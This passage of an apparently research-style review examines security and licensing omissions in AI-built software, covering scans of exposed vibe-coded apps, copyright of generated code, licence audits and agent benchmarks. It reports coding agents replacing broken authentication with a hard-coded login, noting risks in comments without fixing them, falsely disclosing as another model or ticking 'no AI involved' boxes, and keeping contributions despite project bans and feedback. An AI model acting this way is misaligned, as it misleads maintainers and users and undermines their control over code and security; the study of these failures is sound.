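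| Incomplete changes | A new key check that 11 older routes never received | 185 | 12.6% |
| Forgotten obligations | A note to add the password check later | 102 | 6.9% |
| Steps left to the user | Backups that the user was supposed to keep out of the public repository | 68 | 4.6% |
| Insecure instructions | A request to protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher | 11 | 0.7% |
| Invented functions | A call to an encryption function that does not exist | 9 | 0.6% |

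The paper gives no separate total for omissions. The closest category is "hidden security rules", which covers requirements that the user did not state and the code does not meet. Incomplete changes, forgotten obligations and steps left to the user also usually involve something necessary that is missing. Adding those three categories brings the total to 1,001, or 68%. Missing protections seem to account for between 44% and 68% of the vulnerabilities, though some cases in each category could be classified either way. In the revised version of the paper, hidden security rules alone make up 55.5% of 1,186 vulnerabilities.

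The 213 side effects support the earlier suspicion that agents sometimes remove a protection to get a feature working. In one application, the login service failed, so the code compared the visitor's details with a fixed email address and password instead. The reason given in a comment was "Supabase Auth is broken".

### Agent, user or platform?

A scan from outside shows what access an application allows, but not why. If strangers can read a table, the agent may never have written an access rule, the user may have asked the agent to remove one, or the platform may have opened the table by default. Deng and colleagues could investigate further because they had the code, its comments and its history. But they could identify an insecure instruction only if a record of it remained in the repository, so the true number is probably higher than 11, and some faults that look like the agent's may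 have started with a user's request.

To test the agent's role directly, the researchers also chose 15 of the vulnerabilities from three applications, restored the code to its earlier state and asked Claude Code for the same feature again, in the words of a non-expert. The vulnerability returned in 18 of 45 runs (40%), so an ordinary request was enough to produce it in those cases. The rate is probably lower for vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers picked ones they could reproduce.

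Adding that the code should be "ready for production" reduced the figure to 6 of 45. A more technical prompt increased it to 25, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the agent following the detailed instructions more literally. Across all the versions they tried, 32% of the runs that reintroduced a vulnerability showed that the agent knew about the risk. It often left a warning in a comment instead of fixing the code.

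### What Red Access counted

In May 2026, the Israeli security company Red Access reported finding more than 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. News reports disagree about a smaller group of about 5,000. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* says these contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* says they had virtually no security and about 40% of them exposed sensitive data.

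According to Red Access's own article in The Hacker News (2026), roughly 5,000 of the assets looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data. TechTarget gives the same breakdown. Axios' description therefore fits only about two in five of the 5,000.

The 2,000 sensitive applications are 40% of the corporate group but about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets. Neither percentage measures how often AI-built applications expose data. WIRED reports that the researchers found applications through ordinary Google and Bing searches of the platforms' domains. Search engines mostly list pages that anyone can open, so this method favours exposed applications. It also misses applications that owners moved to custom domains.

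### When a public application is meant to be public

The platforms objected that an open application is not necessarily a mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that users can change the setting with one click. Blake Brodie, a spokesperson for Base44, compared the applications to public web pages and told Axios that the owners of two of them had made them public on purpose. Brodie added that it is easy to fill an application with realistic fake data, and WIRED could not confirm that the data it saw was genuine.

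The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain every case. Red Access contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed the exposure, and some Base44 users thanked the company and closed theirs. Axios saw an internal application that listed a health company's active clinical trials, and another with a Brazilian bank's internal finances. Neither organisation had an obvious reason to publish these deliberately. Red Access also found a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, which they may have meant to make public. A few dozen confirmations cannot establish how many of the 2,000 were accidents, particularly as Red Access chose whom to contact. The company also sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity.

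The default setting affects what can be inferred about the owner of an open application. Red Access told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless users changed the setting. Brodie told WIRED that turning off Base44's access controls takes a deliberate action. Both statements can be true, because Axios does not say which tools had the public default. The owner of an open application may never have thought about access if the default was public, but if it was private, somebody must have opened the application, although perhaps without understanding the consequences.

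In a similar case in November, more than 35,000 applications made with Grok Build, Elon Musk's coding agent, were reachable without a login, many of them with customer data, according to Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build*. The report attributes the exposure to the way the tool shares applications. *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also cites default options.

### A larger scan of Lovable projects

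According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the Hamburg security company Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, identified 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. The company included projects whether or not they exposed data, then examined the 34,545 that kept their data in Supabase.

On a first visit without a login, 24,664 of these sites (71% of the Supabase projects) returned rows from their database. Much of this data may be harmless, such as a shop's list of products. Crissy Field found email addresses in the rows from 7,403 sites, which is closer to a measure of harm. Some of these addresses may be business contacts that the owner wanted to publish, but others clearly were not, as with one forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

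The 7,403 sites are 21% of the Supabase projects and 4.7% of all the Lovable projects. The 21% figure is more useful to someone who already runs an application on Supabase. The 4.7% figure is a minimum for Lovable projects as a whole, since Crissy Field did not examine the other 124,496. Palmer's 2025 scan of Lovable's showcase found a rate of 10.3%, but the two scans used different samples and definitions of exposure, so their rates don't establish whether exposure has become more or less common.

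Another reason both figures could be too low is that they include only what a site sends on the first visit, so they would leave out an open table that the application uses only after login. Moltbook's private messages might not have shown up in such a count.

### How two security vendors arrived at 5.5% and 16%

Two sellers of security tools have published rates of critical exposure in AI-built applications that differ by a factor of about three. One reported it in 64 of 1,169 applications (5.5%) and in none of 200 start-up sites. *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), from the other seller, Symbiotic Security, reported it in 173 of 1,072 (16%).

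Selection alone could produce this difference. Symbiotic kept only sites it had confirmed were using Supabase. If 16% of Supabase applications have a critical exposure, and only a third of the applications in the other scan used Supabase while the rest had no database to expose, the rate in that scan would be about 5.4%. Such a mix is plausible, since only 22% of the Lovable projects in Crissy Field's data used Supabase.

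Symbiotic's search method may also have raised its rate. Search engine queries, some written by an AI model, supplied 58% of the sample. One query was for configuration files that search engines had listed by accident, which is an effective way to find careless projects.

Severity rules could explain the difference too. Symbiotic's critical findings break down as follows:

| What a stranger could supposedly do | Sites |
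|---|---|
| Delete records | 172 |
| Change records | 172 |
| Read whole tables | 39 |
| Query columns with sensitive personal data | 34 |
| Add records | 14 |

It is odd that strangers could delete records on 172 sites but read tables on only 39. PostgreSQL's behaviour may explain the difference. The database returns an error when row-level security stops someone from adding a row, but if it hides existing rows from them, a command to delete or change those rows has no effect and returns no error. A scanner that treated the lack of an error as success would therefore report well-protected tables as open.

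Symbiotic says that its scanner modified no data, but does not explain how it confirmed that deletion would work. If all the findings about deleting and changing records were false alarms, between 39 and 87 sites (3.6% to 8.1%) would still have a critical exposure, depending on how much the other three rows overlap. The other vendor's 5.5% falls within that range.

The 16% could also be too low. Symbiotic's scanner tests a database with the site's public key, but it found that key on only 308 sites. If it could not test the others, the 173 sites are 56% of those it tested.

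A single missing header accounts for the 98% in Symbiotic's title. The scan found at least one flaw on 1,046 sites, and exactly 1,046 sites lacked Permissions-Policy, a header that limits the browser features a page may use. Every site in the 98% therefore lacked this header, which Symbiotic rates as a low-severity flaw. Symbiotic also counts a visible public key as a high-severity flaw, although it acknowledges in the same article that the key is "public by design".

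### How human-built applications would compare

The 200 start-up sites are the only comparison group in any of these scans. If 5.5% of start-up sites had a critical exposure, fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 200 would contain none, so chance does not explain the result. But the two groups may differ in more than who wrote the code. A start-up's site may be a few marketing pages with no database behind them, and so no table to leave open, or it may come from a company that pays professional developers.

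Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 75.5% of the applications they examined, compared with 3.7% in data published by OWASP, and suggested that AI agents overlook checks that human developers normally write. In the revised version of the paper, however, they say that the figures are not intended for direct comparison. That caution seems right, because a more thorough search will find more faults in the same code, and the researchers did not put any human-written applications through their own process of four AI audits and a manual review.

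Konala and colleagues scored server configurations written by people and by AI models in the same way and found a modest gap. A similar test for web applications would run the same scanner on AI-built Supabase projects and on hand-built ones of about the same size, age and purpose. Researchers may have to look for hand-built projects among older ones, since agents now create most new databases on Supabase.

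## Missing licences, notices and disclosures of AI use

A scanner can find an open database by requesting rows from it, but no request to a running program will reveal that its code has no licence, because the program works the same way with or without one. The meaning of the omission depends on copyright law and on who or what wrote the code.

### Code without a licence

The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* explains that authors acquire copyright automatically when they create a work, and that only the copyright holder may then copy, distribute or modify it. A licence gives other people the holder's permission to do so. Without one, anyone else who wants to build the code into a product has to ask the author first. The hosting site's terms may allow slightly more. GitHub's, for instance, let other users view a public repository and copy it within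 the site.

EU law has the opposite default for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer). Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the internet, a machine-readable notice is one way to reserve it. Research organisations may still mine a reserved work for scientific research, which Article 3 permits separately.

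If a public repository contains neither a licence nor a reservation against data mining, a company in the EU may not paste the code into its product, but it may copy the code to mine it. An author who dislikes both results has to add a licence that permits reuse and a reservation that prohibits mining.

### When the code may have no owner

These rules assume that the code has an author. In 1965, the US Copyright Office asked whether a computer was merely "an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the creative elements of a work. It reaffirmed that approach in a January 2025 report on AI. According to FSFE's summary, the Office does not think prompts alone give a user enough control to count as the author. The user supplies ideas, while the system determines how to express them and fills in whatever the prompt left out. The same prompt can also produce different results.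 Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't make the user the author, because copyright protects original expression rather than effort.

On this view, code that an AI system wrote alone is in the public domain, so omitting a licence does not reserve any rights. The same omission can therefore have three meanings.

| Who wrote the code | Likely position without a licence | Likely effect of adding a licence |
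|---|---|---|
| A person | All rights reserved | Others may use the code on the stated terms |
| An AI system alone | Nothing to reserve | None, because there is no right to license |
| Both | The human contribution is reserved | Others may use the human contribution on the stated terms |

Programs that mix human-written and generated code are probably the most common case and the hardest to judge. FSFE compares them with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with text by Kris Kashtanova and images from the AI system Midjourney. The Copyright Office accepted Kashtanova's copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the whole, but not in the individual images. By analogy, copying one generated function from a program may not infringe copyright, but copying the entire program may infringe the developer's rights in its structure. A developer who asks a tool to correct their own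 code keeps the copyright in whatever remains recognisably theirs.

A reader usually can't tell which case applies. The FSFE considers it nearly impossible to determine whether a person wrote a particular line. It is safer to treat unlicensed code as if all rights are reserved. Even code with no copyright of its own may reproduce someone else's protected work, and in most countries a person can infringe copyright without knowing it.

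### What the courts have decided

In the best-known US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought copyright for a picture that his AI system had made on its own. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (Mayer Brown, 2026) notes that the human authorship requirement therefore remains in force, but the Supreme Court has not addressed it.

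Thaler's picture involved no human creative contribution, so the case is little help with a program that a developer and an agent wrote together. *Allen v. Perlmutter* is more relevant. Jason Allen used Midjourney extensively to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, then challenged the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office argues that a user who refines AI output may claim only their own original contribution. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*.

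In Europe, a Prague court reached a similar result in 2023 for an AI-generated image, and a Munich court later refused protection for three AI-generated logos. But the Munich court left open whether a user's successive prompts could shape a result enough to reflect their personality. UK and Irish statutes differ more sharply, because they name the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author. No UK court has yet applied that rule to the output of a language model, but the same unlicensed, fully generated program might have a copyright owner in the UK and not in the US.

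*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) disputes the popular belief that AI works never have copyright, and points out that the best-known cases supporting it all come from the US. The question matters commercially because software companies rely on copyright for their licences and valuations, and Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code. Guadamuz suggests that existing law may already be able to deal with such code. That seems plausible for programs that people have substantially designed or edited, but less so for an application that someone described in two lines and never read.

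Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are already documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets. Secrecy does not help an open-source project, which publishes its code and depends on copyright to enforce its licence conditions. If nobody owns the copyright in the code, a licence that requires later versions to remain open has no legal force.

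### Restrictions that disappear between a model and an application

Jewitt and colleagues have published three audits of licences in AI development. The audits cover datasets and models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and applications on GitHub that use the models. They don't identify who or what prepared each repository, so they describe general practice, which agents may copy, rather than how agents in particular behave.

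*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 136,375 repositories whose Python code loads a model from Hugging Face. It compared each model's licence with the repository's, using a table of compatible licences, and found a conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 pairs (35.5%). In most of these, the model's licence imposed restrictions but the repository had a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, which allows almost any use if copies keep the licence text and notices.

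In 109,214 of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, which may prohibit particular uses, and the repository had a permissive one. Without this pattern, the rate would be 5.3%. The EU's compatibility table, which does not account for the special terms of machine-learning licences, gives a rate of 3.2% for the same step.

Some of these conflicts may not be breaches. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning licences commonly let an application's own code have a different licence, provided the original terms accompany it. Many applications also only name a model, which the user's computer then downloads from Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether such an application distributes the model. But someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn about the restrictions. For 86.4% of the conflicts at this step, the researchers' software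 could suggest a licence that would have avoided the problem.

### A label without the licence

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) examines whether projects with permissive licences include the required documents. The researchers selected chains in which a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model all had permissive licences. They used a scanner to search each project's licence files, notices and README (its introductory document), and counted a licence as present if the scanner matched at least 90% of its text.

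| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, only seven had both documents. The likely reason is that Hugging Face is designed for publishers to state the licence in a label on the project's page, while GitHub users conventionally add a licence file.

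The gap between the sites is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers identified an application's licence by reading its files, so an application with no licence text seldom entered the comparison, whereas a dataset or model needed only the label to be included. In their wider collection, 39.8% of applications had no separate licence file, and they cite an earlier study in which 34% of GitHub repositories lacked one.

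Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the full text may fall outside the licence and return the work to ordinary copyright. This is possible, but work labelled "MIT" differs from work with no licence statement, because a publisher who chose the label would probably have difficulty suing someone for relying on it. The missing copyright notice causes a more definite problem, because people who reuse the work are supposed to preserve that notice.

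Applications also often omit notices that do exist. The researchers checked 2,104 links from the few models with both documents to applications that used them. Only 121 of the applications (5.75%) reproduced the model's copyright notice. Here too, it is unclear whether the applications distribute the model.

### How an unknown licence becomes a definite one

The third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no recognisable licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had a definite licence in 88.8% of chains.

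The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications use, is labelled Apache-2.0. Its page lists 21 training datasets, nine of which declare no licence. A developer who checks only the model's licence sees clear permission to use it, although nobody has established that the creators of those nine datasets agreed to any use of their data. The model's publisher has in effect made the closed-world assumption, treating an unstated restriction as no restriction.

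Almost a quarter of the chains in which the model had a known licence ended in an application with none. In chains where the dataset, model and application all had known licences, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while no category of licence with stronger conditions survived more than 7% of the time.

The 62.3% figure counts chains rather than projects, so one popular dataset can affect thousands of chains. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a definite licence. The study also treats the label "other" as unknown, although it sometimes refers to a custom licence that the publisher chose. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models list their training data, so the rest could be better or worse. Courts have also not settled whether a trained model counts as a copy or adaptation of its training data. If it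 doesn't, a model's publisher may be entitled to choose a new licence.

### Do repositories with AI tools have fewer licences?

Contrary to what these audits might suggest, one comparison found licences more often in repositories with a configuration file for an AI coding tool. *Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied repositories owned by people who mention AI agents or vibe coding in their GitHub profiles. It matched 100 repositories that had such a file to 100 that did not, pairing those with the same main programming language and similar age, popularity, number of contributors and number of commits. A licence was present in 59% of the first group and 38% of the second, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

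This does not show that agents add licences. A configuration file means only that the owner set up a tool, and an owner who does so may also be more careful about licensing. The owner could also have written the licence before using any AI. Some repositories without a configuration file may also contain AI-written code, since the researchers found traces of AI tools in the work of 32 of the 50 owners they sampled.

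The measurement is imperfect because Tsuchida and colleagues searched for words associated with licences and reported the result as a feature of the README. Repositories with configuration files had longer READMEs, so such words had more chances to appear. A sentence such as "licence to be decided" might also count as a licence.

None of these four studies measures how often an agent omits a licence. To do that, a researcher would have to ask agents to create and publish projects, with prompts that don't mention licensing, then record what each agent added and what it told the user.

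### A licence nobody chose

Such an experiment should also count licences that the user didn't want. An agent that prepares a repository for publication may add an MIT licence because many public projects have one, and that licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. If the user wanted to keep those rights, adding the licence is a worse error than leaving one out. The user can add a forgotten licence at any time, but people who have already copied code under an unwanted one may have a good argument that they can keep using it.

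The user may not have the right to grant the licence, for instance if an employer owns the code or part of it comes from a project with stricter terms. Jewitt and colleagues describe a much larger case of this mistake, the dataset Books3, which contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under an MIT label. The label gave no valid permission, because whoever attached it did not own the books.

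A test that only checks for a licence file would reward an agent for this error, much as a scanner that only checks that an access rule exists would pass a rule that lets everyone in. The agent should instead ask the user, or leave the licence out and tell the user that others will have no general permission to reuse the code.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, takes a similar view in *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*. The draft proposes wording for AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start work. It says that a person must judge whether output is copyrightable and whether other people's material in it has a suitable licence. An agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message has not checked anything, even though the message suggests that it has.

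### Notices separated from their code

The same draft warns about a mistake that it says agents "cause routinely". A copyright notice often sits at the top of a file and covers everything below it. If an agent moves one function from that file into a new one, the notice stays behind. Tests still pass, and nothing in the new file indicates another owner, so a later reader will probably assume that the function belongs to the project and that the project's licence covers it.

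The draft tells agents to keep notices with the material they cover, and to leave the material out if they can't. It gives no figures for how often agents separate the two, so "routinely" reflects the foundation's experience or judgement. The draft is still under review and is not yet official guidance.

US law treats removing a notice differently from producing code that never had one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers complained that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing or altering copyright information. The court rejected the claim in September, reasoning that the tools create new works that never contained the information.

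In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomes the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, and describes section 1202 as a narrow rule against intentional removal. An agent that moves an existing function and loses its notice comes closer to removal than Copilot did, but it may be hard to show that anyone intended this. The decision concerns only section 1202, so someone who distributes a close copy of protected code can still face an ordinary infringement claim.

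### Contributions that readers take for human work

A missing statement about authorship is harder to interpret than a missing notice, because the reader supplies the default meaning. Maintainers, who decide what enters an open-source project, have traditionally assumed that contributors wrote the code they submitted. FSFE points out that projects now rely almost entirely on contributors' honesty to know whether AI was used. Some contributors have a reason to conceal their use of AI, since disclosing it can complicate the project's licensing.

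The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, recommends that contributors record with each contribution which AI system they used, its version and how it helped. The Apache draft proposes labelling commits "Assisted-by" when a person decided the substance and "Generated-by" when the agent originated it. That distinction would help later readers work out who, if anyone, owns the code.

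According to the Apache Software Foundation, since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text intended to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility for it. A missing label on such text should therefore mean that a person either wrote it or reviewed it and took responsibility, although readers can't verify this from the text.

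### A test of agents in projects that have AI rules

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) measures how agents behave when a project does have rules. It collects 455 rules from 102 open-source communities and introduces RepoComplianceBench, a set of 106 tasks, each based on a simple, real problem from one of 49 repositories. An agent had to fix the problem and write the description for the proposed change.

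The tasks test four kinds of rule. Some projects ban AI-generated contributions, so the agent should decline. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a person. The researchers rebuilt each repository as it stood before the fix, so its history would not contain the answer.

Four agents attempted the tasks: Codex running GPT-5.5, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the unaided condition, the agents received the ordinary repository. The second condition added one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must follow the project's AI policy. The third added the exact text of the relevant rule. In the fourth, an agent that had broken the rule in the unaided condition received a message that identified the rule and asked it to correct the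 submission.

A program checked facts such as which commands had run, and an AI judge assessed the rest against a written guide. A later human check of a random sample of the judge's decisions found no errors. The table gives the share of valid runs that complied in the first three conditions. Its last column counts only the runs that needed correcting.

| Rule | Model | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | Corrected after feedback |
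|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% | 17 of 23 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% | 11 of 25 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% | 18 of 19 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% | 18 of 19 |
| Run required checks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 48% | 46% | 13 of 14 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 8% | 27 of 27 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 92% | 84% | 92% | 2 of 2 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 46% | 42% | 16 of 19 |
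| Decline banned work | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 of 27 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 30 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7 of 30 |

In unaided runs, the agents rarely looked for the rules. They opened the relevant policy in 12 of 347 such runs (3.5%), excluding tasks whose rule was already in a file that the agent loads automatically. The differences in disclosure and checking therefore reflect the agents' habits more than their obedience to the rules. GPT-5.5 usually ran the checks whether or not it knew that the project required them.

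Yang and colleagues found that a reminder raised compliance with the disclosure rules for only two of the four agents, and that neither the reminder nor a quotation made much difference to compliance with the checking rules. Feedback worked far better, but GPT-5.3-Codex still reached only 55% on disclosure, even counting the runs that had complied unaided. These figures are less encouraging than their summary, which reports that a reminder, a quotation or feedback raises compliance with the disclosure and checking rules to between 77% and 100%.

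The feedback condition also depends on a checker that can already identify which rule applies and whether the agent broke it. With about 30 runs per condition, differences of one or two runs mean little. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the exact rates may have changed.

### What a missing disclosure is worth

These rates indicate how much a maintainer can infer from a missing disclosure. Suppose agents write half of 1,000 contributions, and people never claim to have used AI when they haven't. If agents disclose 40% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did unaided, 300 AI contributions and 500 human ones lack a disclosure. The chance that a contribution without a disclosure came from an agent is then 38%, not much below the 50% for all contributions. If agents disclose 77% of the time, as Sonnet 4.6 did when AGENTS.md quoted the rule, the chance falls to 19%.

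In practice, a person may add a disclosure before submitting the agent's work, which the benchmark did not measure. People can also delete one.

Some agents made false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, a competitor's model. Yang and colleagues count this as a violation, which explains much of GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result after feedback. A maintainer who only wants to know whether AI wrote the code is still better off with a wrong model name than with no disclosure. A more serious problem is that agents sometimes ticked a box in the project's form stating that no AI was involved. The software that runs the agent could prevent the wrong names by inserting the model's name itself, since it already knows which model it is running.

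### Rules that ask the agent to stop

Without feedback, no agent declined banned work or left a reserved step to a person, although only nine or ten runs per agent tested the reserved step. After feedback, DeepSeek-V4-Pro handed over the step in three of nine runs and the others never did. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it, perhaps because training rewards them for finishing. They also argue that more capable models resist more strongly, but the evidence for this is thin. It is largely that GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in two.

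The test defined declining so strictly that an agent that fixed the problem and warned the user about the ban would have failed, although the user could then have decided not to submit the work. The agents also had a direct request from a user that conflicted with a repository rule. But even agents that had received the exact rule and a request to withdraw mostly kept their contributions, so ignorance of the rule cannot be the whole explanation.

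The researchers conclude that projects should enforce bans from outside the agent, for example with a required human review or a program that closes AI-written submissions. Such a program has to recognise AI-written submissions, and it will miss many if the agents ignore both the ban and the disclosure rule.

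## Experiments on tests, scanners and AI judges

To measure how well a check detects omissions, researchers need artifacts in which they already know what is missing. Some researchers review code that passed its tests, some rebuild software whose past vulnerabilities are on record, and others delete a line or a fact from a good document. Each approach leaves out some omissions, so its detection rates don't cover them.

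### Code that passed its tests but stayed insecure

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) at Tampere University in Finland looked for silent failures, their term for code that works but has a security flaw. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a language model's work. Some tasks were to write a secure version of unsafe code, and others were to repair a real open-source project. Every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. The researchers discarded crashes and timeouts, then checked the remaining 1,030 results at four levels.

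| Level | What it checks | A result fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Syntax | Python cannot parse the code |
| 1 | Function | Imports, structure or the available tests fail |
| 2 | Known bad patterns | The scanner Bandit reports a high-severity problem |
| 3 | Likely exploitability | A score based on text patterns reaches 15 out of 100 |

A result became a candidate if it passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3. The researchers reviewed all 252 candidates, rejected 82 as false alarms and confirmed 170 silent failures. They classified 82 of the 170 (48.2%) as omissions, 52 as vulnerabilities the agent had introduced, and 36 as inadequate defences.

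In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command. The tests used only harmless input, so they passed.

Bai and colleagues call this an omission because the agent failed to replace something dangerous. Such cases make up 42 of the 82, and another four involve an unsafe setting that the agent left unchanged. In all 46, a reviewer could point to the offending text, so they are closer to errors of commission. Only 26 cases, or 15% of the 170, clearly lacked something. Of these, 22 had no protection of the required kind, and four never cleaned the user's input. The remaining ten are harder to classify, mostly because their safety depends on how someone deploys the code.

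All 170 cases passed the available tests by definition, so the study can't show how often tests miss an omission. It also can't give a rate for ordinary work, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to find unusual or ambiguous kinds of failure.

### Which omissions the scanner could find

The scanner and the exploitability score determined which results the researchers read. The score adds points for text that suggests danger. Data from a web request adds 4 points, and a command that runs another program adds 10. The 10 becomes 15 if both appear in the same code, and 19.5 if the command also matches the vulnerability named in the task. Signs that the original flaw is still present add 10 more, while safe practices subtract up to 10. Code that still runs text from a web request as a command could therefore score

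4 + (10 × 1.5 × 1.3) + 10 = 33.5

which is well above the threshold of 15.

Suppose a program sends any document to anyone who asks for it. Reading a document number from a web request adds 4 points to its score. If the program contains none of the listed dangerous operations, the score stays at 4, or reaches 14 if the code also matches a pattern for the original flaw. Both scores are below 15, so nobody would review the program unless Bandit flagged something in it.

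The published averages suggest this limitation affected the results. The four cases with no input cleaning had an average score of 2.0, so none can have reached 15, and all four must have come from Bandit. The 22 cases with a missing protection averaged 5.8, so at most eight can have reached 15. Most of the clear omissions are therefore in the study because Bandit matched text that was present. A missing check with nothing suspicious nearby would never have become a candidate, so omissions could make up much more than 15% of all silent failures. Amplifying's scanners missed omissions of this kind, reporting nothing in 12 sessions that all lacked login rate limiting.

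### What the reviewer agents missed

Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. These four frameworks produced 115 of the 170 failures. In the three most common patterns, which account for 87 cases, a reviewer agent examined the work and did not stop the flaw.

One task involved reading files that a user named. The planner listed two steps, reading the file and formatting the response, but left out the need to restrict users to a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the features were complete and approved the code. In Marick's terms, this was an omission in the design.

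These cases show that reviewer agents let such flaws through, but not what share they caught. If a reviewer noticed a missing check and the engineer added it, the finished code would be secure and would not appear among the 170. A newer model might catch more than GPT-4o-mini did.

The 36 inadequate defences show why checking only for missing items is not enough. One agent tried to keep users inside a folder by comparing file paths as plain text, which an attacker can get around. A checker that tested only whether a protection was present would have passed it. *Beyond Omission* (2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of three models' answers in Bengali and English. Two of the models did clearly worse in Bengali, where more of the required information was wrong or insufficient, but counting critical omissions showed no difference between the languages.

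### Hidden security tests

Running security tests on the same code is a more direct way to evaluate functional tests. SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, does this with 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, uses SusVibes for a public leaderboard. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) introduced the leaderboard in April.

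*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes tasks that each start from a real vulnerability that a project later fixed. The benchmark's makers removed the affected feature from the code and wrote a request to build it again. The agent receives the request, the rest of the project and the functional tests, but not the security tests that came with the original fix. For the leaderboard, Endor Labs asks agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that the feature once had a vulnerability.

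Before accepting a task, the makers ran the functional and security tests on the old versions of the feature. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. For those two versions, a functional pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about the fix. This is partly because the makers kept only vulnerabilities that the functional tests could not detect.

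The table shows some of the spring results and the most recent ones, from September 2026. The last column gives the share of working solutions that were also secure.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (spring) | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 (spring) | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
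| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

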